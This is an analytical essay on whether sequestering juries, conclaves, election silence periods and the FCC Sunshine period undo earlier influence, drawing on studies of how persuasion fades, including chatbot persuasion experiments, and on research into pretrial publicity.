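# Why isolating jurors, cardinals and voters at the end does not undo earlier influence

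## What do sequestration, conclaves and blackout periods control?

Final-phase isolation means cutting decision-makers off from outside contact or information for a set period that ends with their decision. Courts do this when they sequester a jury, housing the jurors apart from the public and the news during a trial or its deliberations. The Catholic Church does it in the conclave, the closed meeting in which cardinals elect a pope. Many countries have a looser version for voters, a silence period just before an election. Some regulators also have a silence period, such as the "Sunshine period" of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications.

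Critics often say that sequestration, conclaves and blackout periods start too late. By then, jurors, cardinals and voters have already taken in months or years of news and argument, and anyone who wanted to pressure them has had time to do so. The strength of this criticism depends partly on what each arrangement shuts out and for how long.

### Four closed periods

American judges have wide discretion over whether and when to sequester a jury; in North Carolina, the trial judge decides, according to the NC Defender Manual's *Sequestration of Jurors During Trial* (2018). In *United States v. North*, the trial of former White House aide Oliver North, the order issued by Gesell (1989) isolated jurors after they had heard the evidence and been instructed on the law, until they finished deliberating. US marshals had to cut every reference to the trial out of the jurors' newspapers, keep them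 from news broadcasts likely to mention it, read or hold back their mail, and relay their calls, which were allowed only with immediate family. Jurors who are not yet sequestered are under a much weaker restraint, the judge's instructions, and nobody checks their newspapers. The model text in the Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, written for federal courts in the western United States, bars jurors from discussing the case with their families and from following coverage of it.

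The conclave has a sharper boundary. After the cardinals have sworn an oath in the Sistine Chapel, the master of ceremonies orders everyone else out with the words *extra omnes*. *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996), the constitution that governs papal elections, forbids the electors to write to, telephone or talk with outsiders until the result is publicly announced, except in grave and urgent cases. They may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. None of these bans applies the day before, and by then the cardinals have spent up to three weeks in general congregations, their meetings between a pope's death or resignation and the conclave. *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) sets the start of the conclave at fifteen to twenty days after the vacancy, or sooner if every elector has arrived. Cardinals over eighty cannot vote but may attend the congregations,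 so 252 men could take part in the talks in 2025 and 135 in the election (Global Sisters Report, 2025).

An election silence period usually covers voting day and the day before it. In France, for a Sunday election, it runs from midnight between Friday and Saturday until the polls close. Campaigners may not hold rallies, hand out leaflets or broadcast appeals, and nobody may publish new opinion polls. Voters can still talk politics in private and reread anything they like. On the Friday, before the period begins, they can also go to a rally, watch a candidate on television and look up the latest poll.

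The Sunshine period covers only the matters on which FCC commissioners are about to vote at a public meeting. Under the rule printed in FindLaw's *Sunshine period prohibition*, it starts the day after the agency publishes its agenda, typically a week before the meeting, and ends when the agency releases the text of its decision, drops the item or sends it back to staff. During the period, outsiders may not address decision-makers on the merits of a listed matter, in writing or in person, even with the opposing side present. Congress is exempt, according to the FCC's guidance for legislators. In an ordinary rulemaking, a company can argue its case to a commissioner in private as late as the day before the period starts, if it files a public notice of what it argued. The rule also does not stop decision-makers from reading about a listed matter. In *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules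 and Other Procedural Rules* (2011), the FCC acknowledged that the trade press and mass media may expose them to discussion of the pending issues throughout the period.

### The argument that isolation comes too late

The case against relying on isolation runs as follows:

1. Isolation blocks outside inputs only between the moment it starts and the moment it ends.
2. The decision also depends on inputs that reached the deciders before it started.
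3. People who want to sway the result can act before it starts.
4. So isolation alone cannot make a decision independent of outside influence.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. If anything, it gives isolation too much credit, because some outside input still gets through. After *extra omnes*, a preacher whom the cardinals chose beforehand gives the electors a meditation on their duty. At the FCC, commissioners and staff may invite outsiders to make presentations during the closed week. The Media Access Project, an advocacy group, complained that such contacts were increasingly common and asked the agency to stop outsiders from seeking invitations. The FCC kept the exemption, reasoning that important issues can arise late and staff must be able to resolve them.

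The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a claim about people and could be false. It would be false if isolation worked as a washout period, a time without exposure that is long enough for an earlier influence to fade before the vote. The closed periods above look short for that purpose: two days for a French voter, about a week for an FCC commissioner, and for North's jurors only as long as they needed to reach a verdict. But this is a guess until someone measures how fast persuasion fades.

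The trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer convicted of murdering George Floyd, shows how much jurors can hear about a case before they are sequestered. Floyd died in May 2020 and jury selection began in March 2021. The trial judge refused to move the trial because the coverage had reached every part of the state, according to the appeal court's opinion in *State of Minnesota vs. Derek Michael Chauvin* (Reyes, 2023). In the middle of jury selection, the city announced a $27 million settlement with Floyd's estate. Chauvin's lawyers asked the judge to move the trial, postpone it or fully sequester the jury at once. The judge declined to sequester the jury, questioned the seven jurors already seated and excused two of them over what they had heard about the settlement. He later refused to postpone the trial as well, because the coverage was unlikely to stop. The jury was fully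 sequestered only for deliberations, according to a later trial court order published by Minnesota Courts. Sequestering the jury when Chauvin's lawyers asked would have kept out news from mid-March onward, but it would not have undone any influence from the settlement announcement or the preceding nine and a half months of coverage.

How far premise 3 holds varies a good deal between the four institutions. It is strongest at the FCC, where everyone knows who the commissioners are and the published agenda tells interested parties that time is running out. The agency even moved the start of the closed period from the release of the agenda to the following day, after commenters argued that parties deserved fair warning to make their final arguments. Cardinals are also known in advance, often for years. Jurors are not. Before selection nobody can lobby a particular juror, because there is no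 juror yet, and the most that an interested party can do is to work on opinion in the whole district from which the court will draw. (News coverage does not need anyone's intention behind it to leave a mark, so premise 2 can hold for a jury even where premise 3 is weak.)

The conclusion is therefore modest, and the word "alone" matters in it. The four steps do not imply that isolation is pointless. They also do not establish complete displacement, in which all lobbying or persuasion moves from a closed stage to one that is still open. A closed week may prevent some pressure altogether. Showing that isolation only moves pressure would require evidence of what lobbyists do when the last stage closes.

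Starting the isolation earlier would be expensive. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* puts the bill for sequestering O.J. Simpson's jury at nearly $3 million, and describes a jury that eventually revolted. The bigger obstacle is that a court cannot isolate jurors it has not yet picked, and no state could isolate its electorate for a year. Even if the isolation lasted much longer, people would already have opinions when it began.

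### How earlier influence gets in

Earlier influence here means anything that, before isolation began, shaped the people deciding, how they were chosen or what options they had. A remedy for one of these three kinds of influence may do nothing about the others.

Critics of sequestration usually focus on the influence that stays in the deciders' minds. A juror who has watched months of coverage enters the jury room with whatever she still believes because of it. A useful measure of this is retention, the share of an initial change in opinion that remains after a given time. If retention is low, a pause before the decision lets much of the earlier influence fade, but if it is high, the pause mostly prevents new impressions from being added.

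Influence can also act through the choice of who decides. Only cardinals elect a pope, and popes appoint the cardinals, so a pope can shape the choice of his successor by whom he promotes. John Thavis, a Vatican journalist, told the Global Sisters Report that Francis had made a point of appointing cardinals from distant places. In jury trials, the lawyers and the judge influence who serves through voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors to find those who cannot be impartial. The effect of selecting members does not depend on their remembering a message, so a period of silence does not weaken it, even if it lasts a year.

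The third route runs through the options and information that deciders receive. FCC commissioners vote on items that staff have prepared, so a lobbyist who persuaded the staff two months ago doesn't need to speak during the closed week, because the argument is already in the text. The FCC's *Ex Parte Presentations in Commission Proceedings* (1997) reflected this by counting as decision-making personnel any employee who might be involved in formulating a decision, which extended the ban on contacts well beyond the commissioners. Jurors, likewise, choose among charges that a prosecutor selected, on evidence that a judge admitted. The conclave is unusual in leaving the options formally wide open, since each elector writes a name on a blank ballot and may choose someone outside the College of Cardinals. But by then the general congregations have done much to shape which names seem plausible.

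### What isolation is good for

A defender of isolation can accept all four steps and reply that isolation is meant to protect people from threats and leaks while they decide. John Paul II banned recording and transmitting devices to protect the electors from the indiscretion of others and from threats to their freedom of decision. He did not claim that seclusion would erase earlier influence. In the Chauvin case, according to a filing published by Minnesota Courts, the judge found strong reasons to believe that there were threats to the jurors' safety and impartiality. Protesters had harassed the defendants and their lawyers, and one had rammed a lawyer's truck with a bicycle. Such threats are most dangerous when the deciders are known and the vote is near, which is when isolation applies. Isolation also covers the period when a partial vote could leak, since that can happen only after voting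 begins.

Bribery fits the pattern less well, because a buyer can make the deal before isolation begins. Under John Paul II's rules, anyone who buys or sells a vote for pope is excommunicated, but the election remains valid so that nobody can later contest the pope's title on this ground. Isolation still helps a little, because it makes a deal hard to renegotiate or check on during the voting.

The FCC's main concern is late claims that nobody can answer. Participants in a 2009 FCC workshop pointed out that last-minute presentations most hurt parties with little money or with offices far from the Commission, because these parties may not learn of the presentations in time to respond. The closed week gives the commissioners what the agency calls a "period of repose". Any cut-off creates a new last moment just before it, so the FCC allows a short time for replies. If a lobbyist makes a presentation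 on the day the agenda comes out, the notice of it is due the next business day, and opponents have one further business day to reply, even though the closed period has begun. An election silence that binds both campaigns has no such step, so if a false claim appears an hour before the silence starts, the rival campaign cannot reply until voting is over.

The second part of the defence is that much earlier influence is public, and opponents can answer it. In 1977 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the FCC's rules on pay cable television after finding that the agency had held undocumented private discussions throughout the rulemaking. The court called even the possibility of one record for the public and another for insiders "intolerable". The agency then adopted disclosure rules, and since 2011 it has required a public notice of every private oral presentation in an ordinary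 rulemaking. Public argument, with time to reply, is arguably what ought to shape a decision, including a voter's choice after a campaign.

American courts take much the same attitude to jurors. Reyes quotes the Supreme Court's remark that "juror impartiality, we have reiterated, does not require ignorance". The legal test is whether jurors can set aside their impressions and decide on the evidence. *Prejudicial Publicity in Criminal Trials* (Flynn, 1993) reports that some commentators think worry about publicity is exaggerated, and cites defendants who were acquitted after extensive coverage. Those acquittals are weak evidence, because we don't know how the same juries would have voted without the coverage. The legal test works only if people can tell what has influenced them and set it aside when asked, which psychologists can check.

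This is a good defence, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that isolation makes a decision independent. Isolation protects only the final stage, and earlier influence has to be controlled in other ways. Conclave law already does this with bans that apply long before the cardinals are isolated. John Paul II forbade cardinals to make plans for the succession while a pope is alive without consulting that pope, to pass on a government's veto, or to bind their votes by any pact, and he made excommunication the penalty for the last two. He left cardinals free to exchange views about the election while the office is vacant, so he evidently did not consider all earlier influence improper.

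The appeal to openness also applies only to influence that others can see and answer. FCC lobbying leaves written records. The general congregations are held under an oath of secrecy, but the cardinals can at least answer one another. When influence reaches each person privately and gradually over years, opponents have nothing to reply to, and even the person influenced may not notice it.

That last possibility is why the question comes up in artificial intelligence. An alignment target is the set of values or preferences that an AI system is built to serve. One way to obtain it would be to ask citizens, for instance through a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The organisers might keep AI out of the whole deliberation so that the answer is the members' own. But if members had relied on AI systems for years for advice and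 explanations of the news, and this had changed their values, the assembly could report the influence of existing systems as the will of the public, and developers would then build the next systems to serve it. Excluding AI would block new inputs for some days or weekends, but it would not remove what members had already absorbed, or any effect of AI on who agreed to take part or on the briefing papers. Whether long use of AI does change people's values, and by how much, is a separate factual question.

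## How much of an earlier influence is left when the decision is made?

The best reply to the argument against isolation is that people forget. Whether this defeats premise 2 depends on how fast the earlier influence fades and how long the blackout lasts.

A convenient measure of the speed is the half-life, the time in which half of an effect disappears. If an effect loses the same proportion of its strength every day, retention after L days is

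share left = 2^(−L/h)

where h is the half-life in days. With a half-life of three days, a two-week blackout leaves 4% of the effect. With a half-life of 90 days, it leaves 90%. The formula also works backwards: anyone who knows what share was left on a given day can solve for h.

### What is left after a month

Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments with chatbots, which can hold persuasive conversations with thousands of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after an AI model tried to persuade them in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the first of the three experiments, the researchers surveyed people again after a month and found that 36%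 of the immediate effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

In an American experiment, a similar share of the influence remained. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. More than 2,300 people took part, and each talked with a chatbot for about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Roughly one-third of the effect was left after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the work.

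At the middle of the British range, 39% of the influence remains after 30 days, which implies a half-life of about 22 days. (The ends of the range give 20 and 24 days, and the American figure gives 19.) With a 22-day half-life, about 94% of a voter's earlier shift remains after the two-day French election silence, and about 80% remains after the FCC's closed week. The shift would take about 73 days to fall to 10%. No country silences a campaign for that long, but a court can gain as much time by postponing a trial, provided the coverage stops in the meantime.

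None of these studies measured the 94% figure, which is calculated by assuming that the effect fades at a constant rate. A measurement at one month cannot show what happened during the first two days. If people lose a large part of the effect overnight and the rest slowly, even a short silence removes more of it than the formula predicts.

### A fast-fading part and a lasting part

There is good reason to doubt the constant rate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, who ranged from members of the public to world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. Each argued by text for a position on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. In September 2026, five to ten months later (median ten), the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, a little over two-thirds of the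 original participants, rated the same issues again. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A half-life of 22 days predicts that less than a hundredth of 1% of an effect survives for ten months, which here would be about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 14% of the AI effect survived. One simple way to reconcile the one-month and ten-month results is to suppose that persuasion has two parts, one that fades within weeks and one that stays:

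share left = r + (1 − r) × 2^(−L/f)

Here r is the lasting share of the influence and f is the half-life of the rest. If r is 14%, f has to be about 17 days to leave 39% after a month. The lasting share makes little difference in short blackouts, with 93% of the influence left after two days and 78% after a week, but it matters a great deal in long ones because the influence never falls below 14%.

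This curve is only a sketch. It joins results from experiments that used different AI models and different participants, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can be made to fit any two measurements. The lasting part of the effect may also be fading slowly, in which case a survey after three years would find nothing. Its size is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, or from about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, which means they had not committed to its analysis in advance. The lasting effect may not extend to behaviour either. In a companion experiment, a conversation with AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

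An average also doesn't show how the remaining influence is distributed across people. If 14% of the average shift remains, everyone could have kept about a seventh of their shift, or about a seventh of the people could have kept all of theirs while the rest returned to their original views. The two cases have much the same effect on an election, but on a jury of twelve that must agree, one member whose mind changed for good can matter more than twelve members who each lean slightly.

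The ten-month results are too imprecise to show that persuasion by AI lasts and persuasion by people does not. The confidence interval for the human persuaders reaches up to 1.9 points, about a quarter of their initial effect, so they may have kept as large a share as the AI did. In another experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), people read arguments for immigration from a chatbot or a human. Among the 3,412 who answered again after five weeks, both groups still differed from the placebo group, with no distinguishable difference between chatbot and human.

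### Campaign advertising and canvassing

Political scientists had found rapid fading before chatbots existed. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised when and how heavily a governor's campaign advertised in different Texas media markets. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, also found that most of the effect of advertising wears off quickly, but that part of it lasted for weeks in a presidential race, which is the same combination of fast and slow fading.

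Canvassing and other personal contact give weaker support to the case for isolation, because they often have little effect to begin with. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled dozens of field experiments and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day did persuade some voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect also faded. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers had lasting effects on political attitudes.

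A silence period before an election is most likely to work against the last burst of television advertising. Advertising that works for only a few days has to run close to the vote, so the ban blocks it when it would be most useful, and the effect of whatever voters saw just before the ban has begun to fade by the time they vote. The ban does little about an opinion that a voter formed in the spring and still holds in the autumn, because whatever was going to fade has already faded.

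### Fading within a week, and no fading in two

How long an influence lasts seems to depend at least as much on what it changes as on who exerts it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican and explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. A control group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. Right after the conversation, the first group rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly than the control group did on a 100-point scale. A week later, among the 924 of 1,104 people who came back, the gap was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. Because so many people gave ratings near zero, the researchers also compared ranks instead of points, and by that measure about 21% of the effect remained.

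Retention of 21% after a week implies a half-life of about three days. Isolation can reduce an influence that fades this quickly. A week's blackout removes about four-fifths of it, and two days remove over a third. Lira Luttges and colleagues note that the effects of other brief attempts to reduce hostility between parties also fade, including those of conversations between human opponents, which had disappeared by a three-month follow-up. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also reports quick fading, with the effect of voice conversations about party preferences at 0.8% a week later.

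At the other extreme, Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, found an effect that had not faded after 14 days. They measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Half of the 400 participants had a structured dialogue in which an AI model explained the idea and asked them to apply it and to come up with situations from their own lives in which it would help. The other half had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The dialogue raised scores by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale relative to the control group, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

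The experiment could not have ruled out a good deal of fading, even though that result looks like perfect retention. The confidence interval for the change between the two measurements includes a loss of up to 0.091 points, about half of the effect. An effect with a half-life of 22 days would lose 36% in two weeks, which is well inside that range. The dialogue also asked people to practise a way of thinking, and the effect of practice might last longer than the effect of hearing one side of a policy argument.

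*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about how long influence lasts, and the one most directly about values. In each of eight rounds, 53 participants recruited at the University of Hong Kong read a short account of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. They rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In half of the rounds the chatbot tried to shift the rating without saying so, and in the other half it chatted about neutral topics such as pets. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same acts once more. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. When it had argued for strictness, which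 it did with only 26 of the 47, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings after the neutral chats did not change significantly.

So there was no sign of fading, and the abstract describes effects that strengthened. But the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant in either direction, and the study is too small to settle whether the effects fade. With a half-life of 22 days, the half-point shift towards leniency would have shrunk by about 0.2 points by the follow-up. That is hard to detect with 47 people whose ratings differ by a point or more.

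The design raises a second difficulty because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when their first rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme first answers tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The neutral rounds only partly check for this, because they mix high and low first ratings, whose movements can cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation. Even so, the shift did not carry over reliably to a closely related judgment, how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot's overall effect on that judgment had disappeared after two weeks.

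Teng and colleagues also suggest that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. Their own study had no human persuaders, so they are comparing different tasks from different laboratories. Other researchers compared human and chatbot persuaders directly after five weeks and found no support for the suggestion.

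Converting each result into the half-life that would produce it makes the spread plain.

| Follow-up | What the conversation changed | Time passed | Share left | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 21% (by rank) | 3 days |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All | No fading found |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgments of immorality | 2 weeks | All | No fading found |
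| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third | 19 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on policy | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI only | Opinions on policy | 10 months (median) | 14% | About 106 days |

If all influence faded at one constant rate, the last column would show the same number throughout. Among the studies that found fading, the implied half-life is longer where more time had passed, as would happen if part of the influence fades quickly and part lasts. Or warm feelings towards a group may wear off sooner than an opinion backed by a list of facts. The studies differ in too many ways at once to separate these explanations. Either way, choosing a sensible length for a blackout requires knowing what kind of influence it is meant to remove.

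### When the influence comes every day

All of these experiments measure how much effect remains from one conversation or a few. In real life, earlier influence often comes in small doses over a long time, from a newspaper, a circle of colleagues or an AI system that someone consults each morning. The effects of these doses can add up even though each one fades.

Suppose that a person receives one nudge a day, always in the same direction and always of the same size, with the 22-day half-life from the one-month studies. On any given day, today's nudge counts in full, yesterday's at 97%, the one before at 94%, and so on. The total approaches

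1 / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

times the daily nudge, which for h = 22 is about 32. It gets halfway there in 22 days. A nudge of a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale would be too small for almost any experiment to notice. Repeated daily, it would build up to about three points, roughly what Lin and colleagues' chatbots achieved in a single conversation.

A blackout removes the same proportion of this total as of a single nudge, but the total is much larger. About 30 daily nudges' worth remains after two days of silence, and about 26 after a week. Reducing the total to the size of one fresh nudge would take 110 days without any exposure. If 14% of each daily nudge never faded, the total would never level off, and after a year the permanent part alone would equal about 51 daily nudges.

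That last figure shows the limits of the model. Someone who already agrees completely cannot move any further, and most people also hear from the other side. Later nudges may also be weaker because the person has heard the argument before. If the effect of each nudge falls off quickly, the total might be five times the daily effect instead of 32 times.

There is little evidence on whether nudges weaken with repetition. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions followed its advice slightly more from one session to the next. They showed no sign of growing resistant, but taking advice is not the same as changing one's values. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that existing studies often look only at the immediate effect of a single exposure. It introduces a dataset that could help, in which 770 Italian adults held persuasive conversations with AI in four waves. Hackenburg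 and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

### What nobody has measured

Participants in the follow-ups were not isolated between the two surveys, and they went on reading the news, arguing with friends and using whatever AI systems they liked. Some of the recorded fading may therefore come from hearing opposing arguments, which a blackout prevents. Earlier influence might fade more slowly for a sequestered juror, or during a silent week at the FCC, than the table suggests. Discussion among the isolated people could make it fade faster if some of them hold opposing views and say so.

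Ordinary life can also sustain an influence that would otherwise have faded. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which patients had access to a chatbot around a medical visit. Their access ended right after the visit, but the chatbot's effect on their medical tests was still present three to six months later. The paper suggests that a single exposure may have changed what patients ask for, or that they may have gone on consulting other AI tools on their own. An enforced break would end the influence only if the second explanation is right.

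The largest gap in the evidence is on influence that builds up over years. The longest follow-up was ten months, after conversations that typically lasted fifteen minutes. To measure how the influence of years of AI use fades, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use AI or go without it for years, then take it away from the users and track their opinions. No one has done this. The existing half-lives may not apply to long-term influence, because a view held for years supports other views and habits, and people may choose friends and sources that agree with it. Most of the persuasion experiments also gave the chatbot a position to argue for, which is unlike most everyday use.

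If citizens stopped using AI for three months before they deliberated, about 6% of an effect with a 22-day half-life would remain. Under the version with a lasting part, about 16% would remain, and a value that has become part of how someone lives might hardly fade at all.

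## Does what jurors learned before the trial survive into the verdict?

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether early influence reaches a jury's verdict, mostly by studying pretrial publicity, the news and social media coverage of a case that potential jurors see before the trial. This is a demanding test of premise 2, the claim that a decision depends on inputs from before isolation began. During the trial, jurors hear evidence from both sides, a judge tells them to ignore the coverage, and they have to defend their views to one another, all of which could weaken its influence. If the influence persists anyway, a few days of isolation are unlikely to remove it.

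### The standard experiment

In most experiments, volunteers acting as jurors read news about a case, return some days later to watch a trial, and vote. Researchers randomly assign what each group reads, so a consistent difference between the groups' verdicts comes from the coverage.

Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes a typical experiment that Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy ran in 2020. They used footage from the real trial of a babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy. Some of their 495 students read articles that made the babysitter look bad, others read articles that turned suspicion on the boy's parents, and a control group read unrelated crime stories. A week later the students watched a 21-minute edit of the trial and voted individually. They then deliberated for 25 minutes in groups of four to six and voted again.

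Publicity can have a large effect when jurors have little other information. For *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002) had 72 students read a short article about a lawsuit and then a one-page summary of the case, in which a woman blamed a chemical company for her ovarian cancer. After a neutral article, 46% found the company liable. The figure was 75% when the article mentioned earlier lawsuits and an alleged cover-up, and 25% when it mentioned the woman's earlier ovarian problems and her criminal record. With only 24 students in each group, these percentages are imprecise, and the difference between 46% and 25% was only marginally significant. The students also read the article and the summary in one sitting, so the article's influence had no time to fade.

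A meta-analysis is less sensitive to such accidents because it pools the results of many studies. In 1999 Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 studies with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative coverage were more likely to find a defendant guilty than people who had seen less of it or none, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021). Seven psychologists filed this brief with the US Supreme Court in support of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers. It argues for one side and cites experiments that several of the seven ran. But Devine, Clayton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999. They listed publicity among the factors with consistent effects on jury decisions.

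*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, pooled 98 measured effects. It found that coverage against defendants made people think them guiltier, and coverage in their favour did the opposite. The size of the effect varied with the delay between the coverage and the vote, the type of crime, what the control group had read, whether the case was real, and whether the study measured individual jurors' votes or whole juries' verdicts. No single number therefore describes how strongly publicity affects verdicts. Effect sizes also differed between published and unpublished studies, so reading only journal articles may give a skewed picture.

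### A real case, followed for ten weeks

Some judges have dismissed these experiments as artificial. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, mention the judge in the Oklahoma City bombing case, who trusted his own experience in court more than research based on simulated trials. The two researchers designed an experiment to answer such doubts.

The study followed the prosecution of three New York police officers over the death of Sean Bell, whom police shot the night before his wedding. The 115 participants in New York had come across the coverage in daily life during the 14 months before the trial. Another 156 participants in Boston, where hardly anyone knew of the case, read five or ten newspaper articles favouring either the prosecution or the defence two weeks before the trial started. Both groups then received the testimony online in six sessions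 over ten weeks, while the real trial was under way.

In Boston, 62.8% of those who had read articles favouring the prosecution found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40% of those who had read articles favouring the defence. In New York, the figures were 72.4% for participants the researchers classed as biased towards the prosecution and 40.6% for those classed as biased towards the defence. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), the journal article on the same experiment, also reports that people who had seen more coverage were more biased.

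The 23-point gap in Boston is a better measure of the effect of coverage than the New York result, because New Yorkers chose their own news. Someone who already distrusted the police might both follow critical coverage and vote to convict. The New York result still shows that the laboratory pattern also appears among people who weren't assigned articles to read.

### How an early belief gets through a trial

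The leading explanation is that an early belief changes how jurors interpret later evidence. People watching a trial usually lean towards one side before it ends, and they tend to interpret the next piece of evidence in that side's favour. This strengthens their leaning, which then affects how they interpret the piece after that. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion.

Bakhshay and colleagues report that in a 2004 study by Hope, Memon and McGeorge, people who had seen negative news coverage before a mock trial were more likely than a control group to think the prosecution was ahead while the trial was under way. If a witness then says that the defendant left the building in a hurry, a juror who already thinks him guilty may conclude that he was fleeing a crime, while another may assume he was late. In recordings of 30 mock juries, jurors who had read coverage against the defendant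 more often treated ambiguous evidence as support for the prosecution, and they rarely interpreted new evidence in the defence's favour.

Jurors also organise evidence into a story. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie asked people to watch a mock trial and reason aloud towards a verdict. Most of the reasoning was narrative, and people filled gaps in the story with things nobody had presented at the trial. A juror who has followed the news already has a story and material to fill the gaps.

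Jurors' feelings towards the defendant matter as well. *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* (2011) measured mock jurors' emotions before and after they read the coverage, and again after the trial. These emotions, how credible jurors found the defendant, and how far they distorted the evidence helped to account statistically for the coverage's effect on guilt ratings.

Jurors can also remember a fact well but be wrong about where they learned it. In several experiments, mock jurors said with high confidence that they had heard something at the trial when they had read it in the news. Thorley and colleagues had 124 people watch a murder trial, and some then read a transcript of a jury's discussion that contained six false details favouring the prosecution. These readers attributed 31% of the false details to the trial, and those who made the most mistakes were the most likely to convict.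 Such mistakes make it hard to obey an instruction to disregard the news, because jurors must first know which facts came from it.

Memory errors are probably not the main cause, though. Ruva and Christina Guenther tested 648 students in a 2017 experiment, which Palo Alto University's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* summarises. Those who had read coverage against the defendant confused news with testimony more often than the control group. But the differences in memory were small, and all groups remembered the evidence well. Ruva and Guenther found that publicity affected guilt ratings through how jurors interpreted the evidence and how credible they found the defendant.

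Jurors often fail to notice that pretrial publicity has influenced them. In 1975, Sue and colleagues gave about 150 mock jurors neutral or negative coverage, asked them whether they could be impartial, and excused those who said no. Among the rest, 53% of those who had read negative coverage voted guilty, compared with 23% of those who had read neutral coverage. We would expect this if publicity makes the evidence look stronger, because a juror could then sincerely say that she is voting guilty because of the testimony.

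When isolation begins with deliberation, as it did in the Chauvin trial, jurors have already heard all the evidence and interpreted it in light of whatever they believed at the start. Even if they then forgot every article they had read about the case, their view of the testimony could preserve the bias. Follow-up surveys that measure only whether an opinion has faded may miss this, because most of them don't have people make another judgment that the opinion could influence before it fades.

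### Delay, instructions and a training video

Courts sometimes postpone a trial to let the effect of publicity fade. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll tested this in 1990 with nearly 800 mock jurors and a twelve-day delay. Factual publicity lost some of its effect during the delay, but emotional publicity did not.

But after twelve days, an effect with the 22-day half-life implied by the chatbot studies would still have 69% of its strength, and researchers can easily miss a loss of less than a third. The same objection applies more strongly to a 1986 experiment by Davis, who found no difference between showing people the coverage immediately before the trial materials and showing it a week earlier. It is also unclear how much emotion adds. *Methodological considerations in pretrial publicity research* compared emotional and factual articles that were equally damaging and found that they biased jurors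 about equally. The paper reports no test of whether one kind fades faster, so the effect of emotional coverage may still last longer even if it starts no stronger.

A study of 50people who had lived through long and heavy coverage of a real fraud case gives some support to that possibility. Honess and colleagues first asked them what they remembered. Those whose memories came with emotion or opinion were more inclined to side with the prosecution after a realistic re-enactment of the trial, and more confident of guilt. Those who remembered only facts showed no such tendency. But the researchers did not control how people remembered the case, and some may have been angry because they had already decided that the defendants were guilty.

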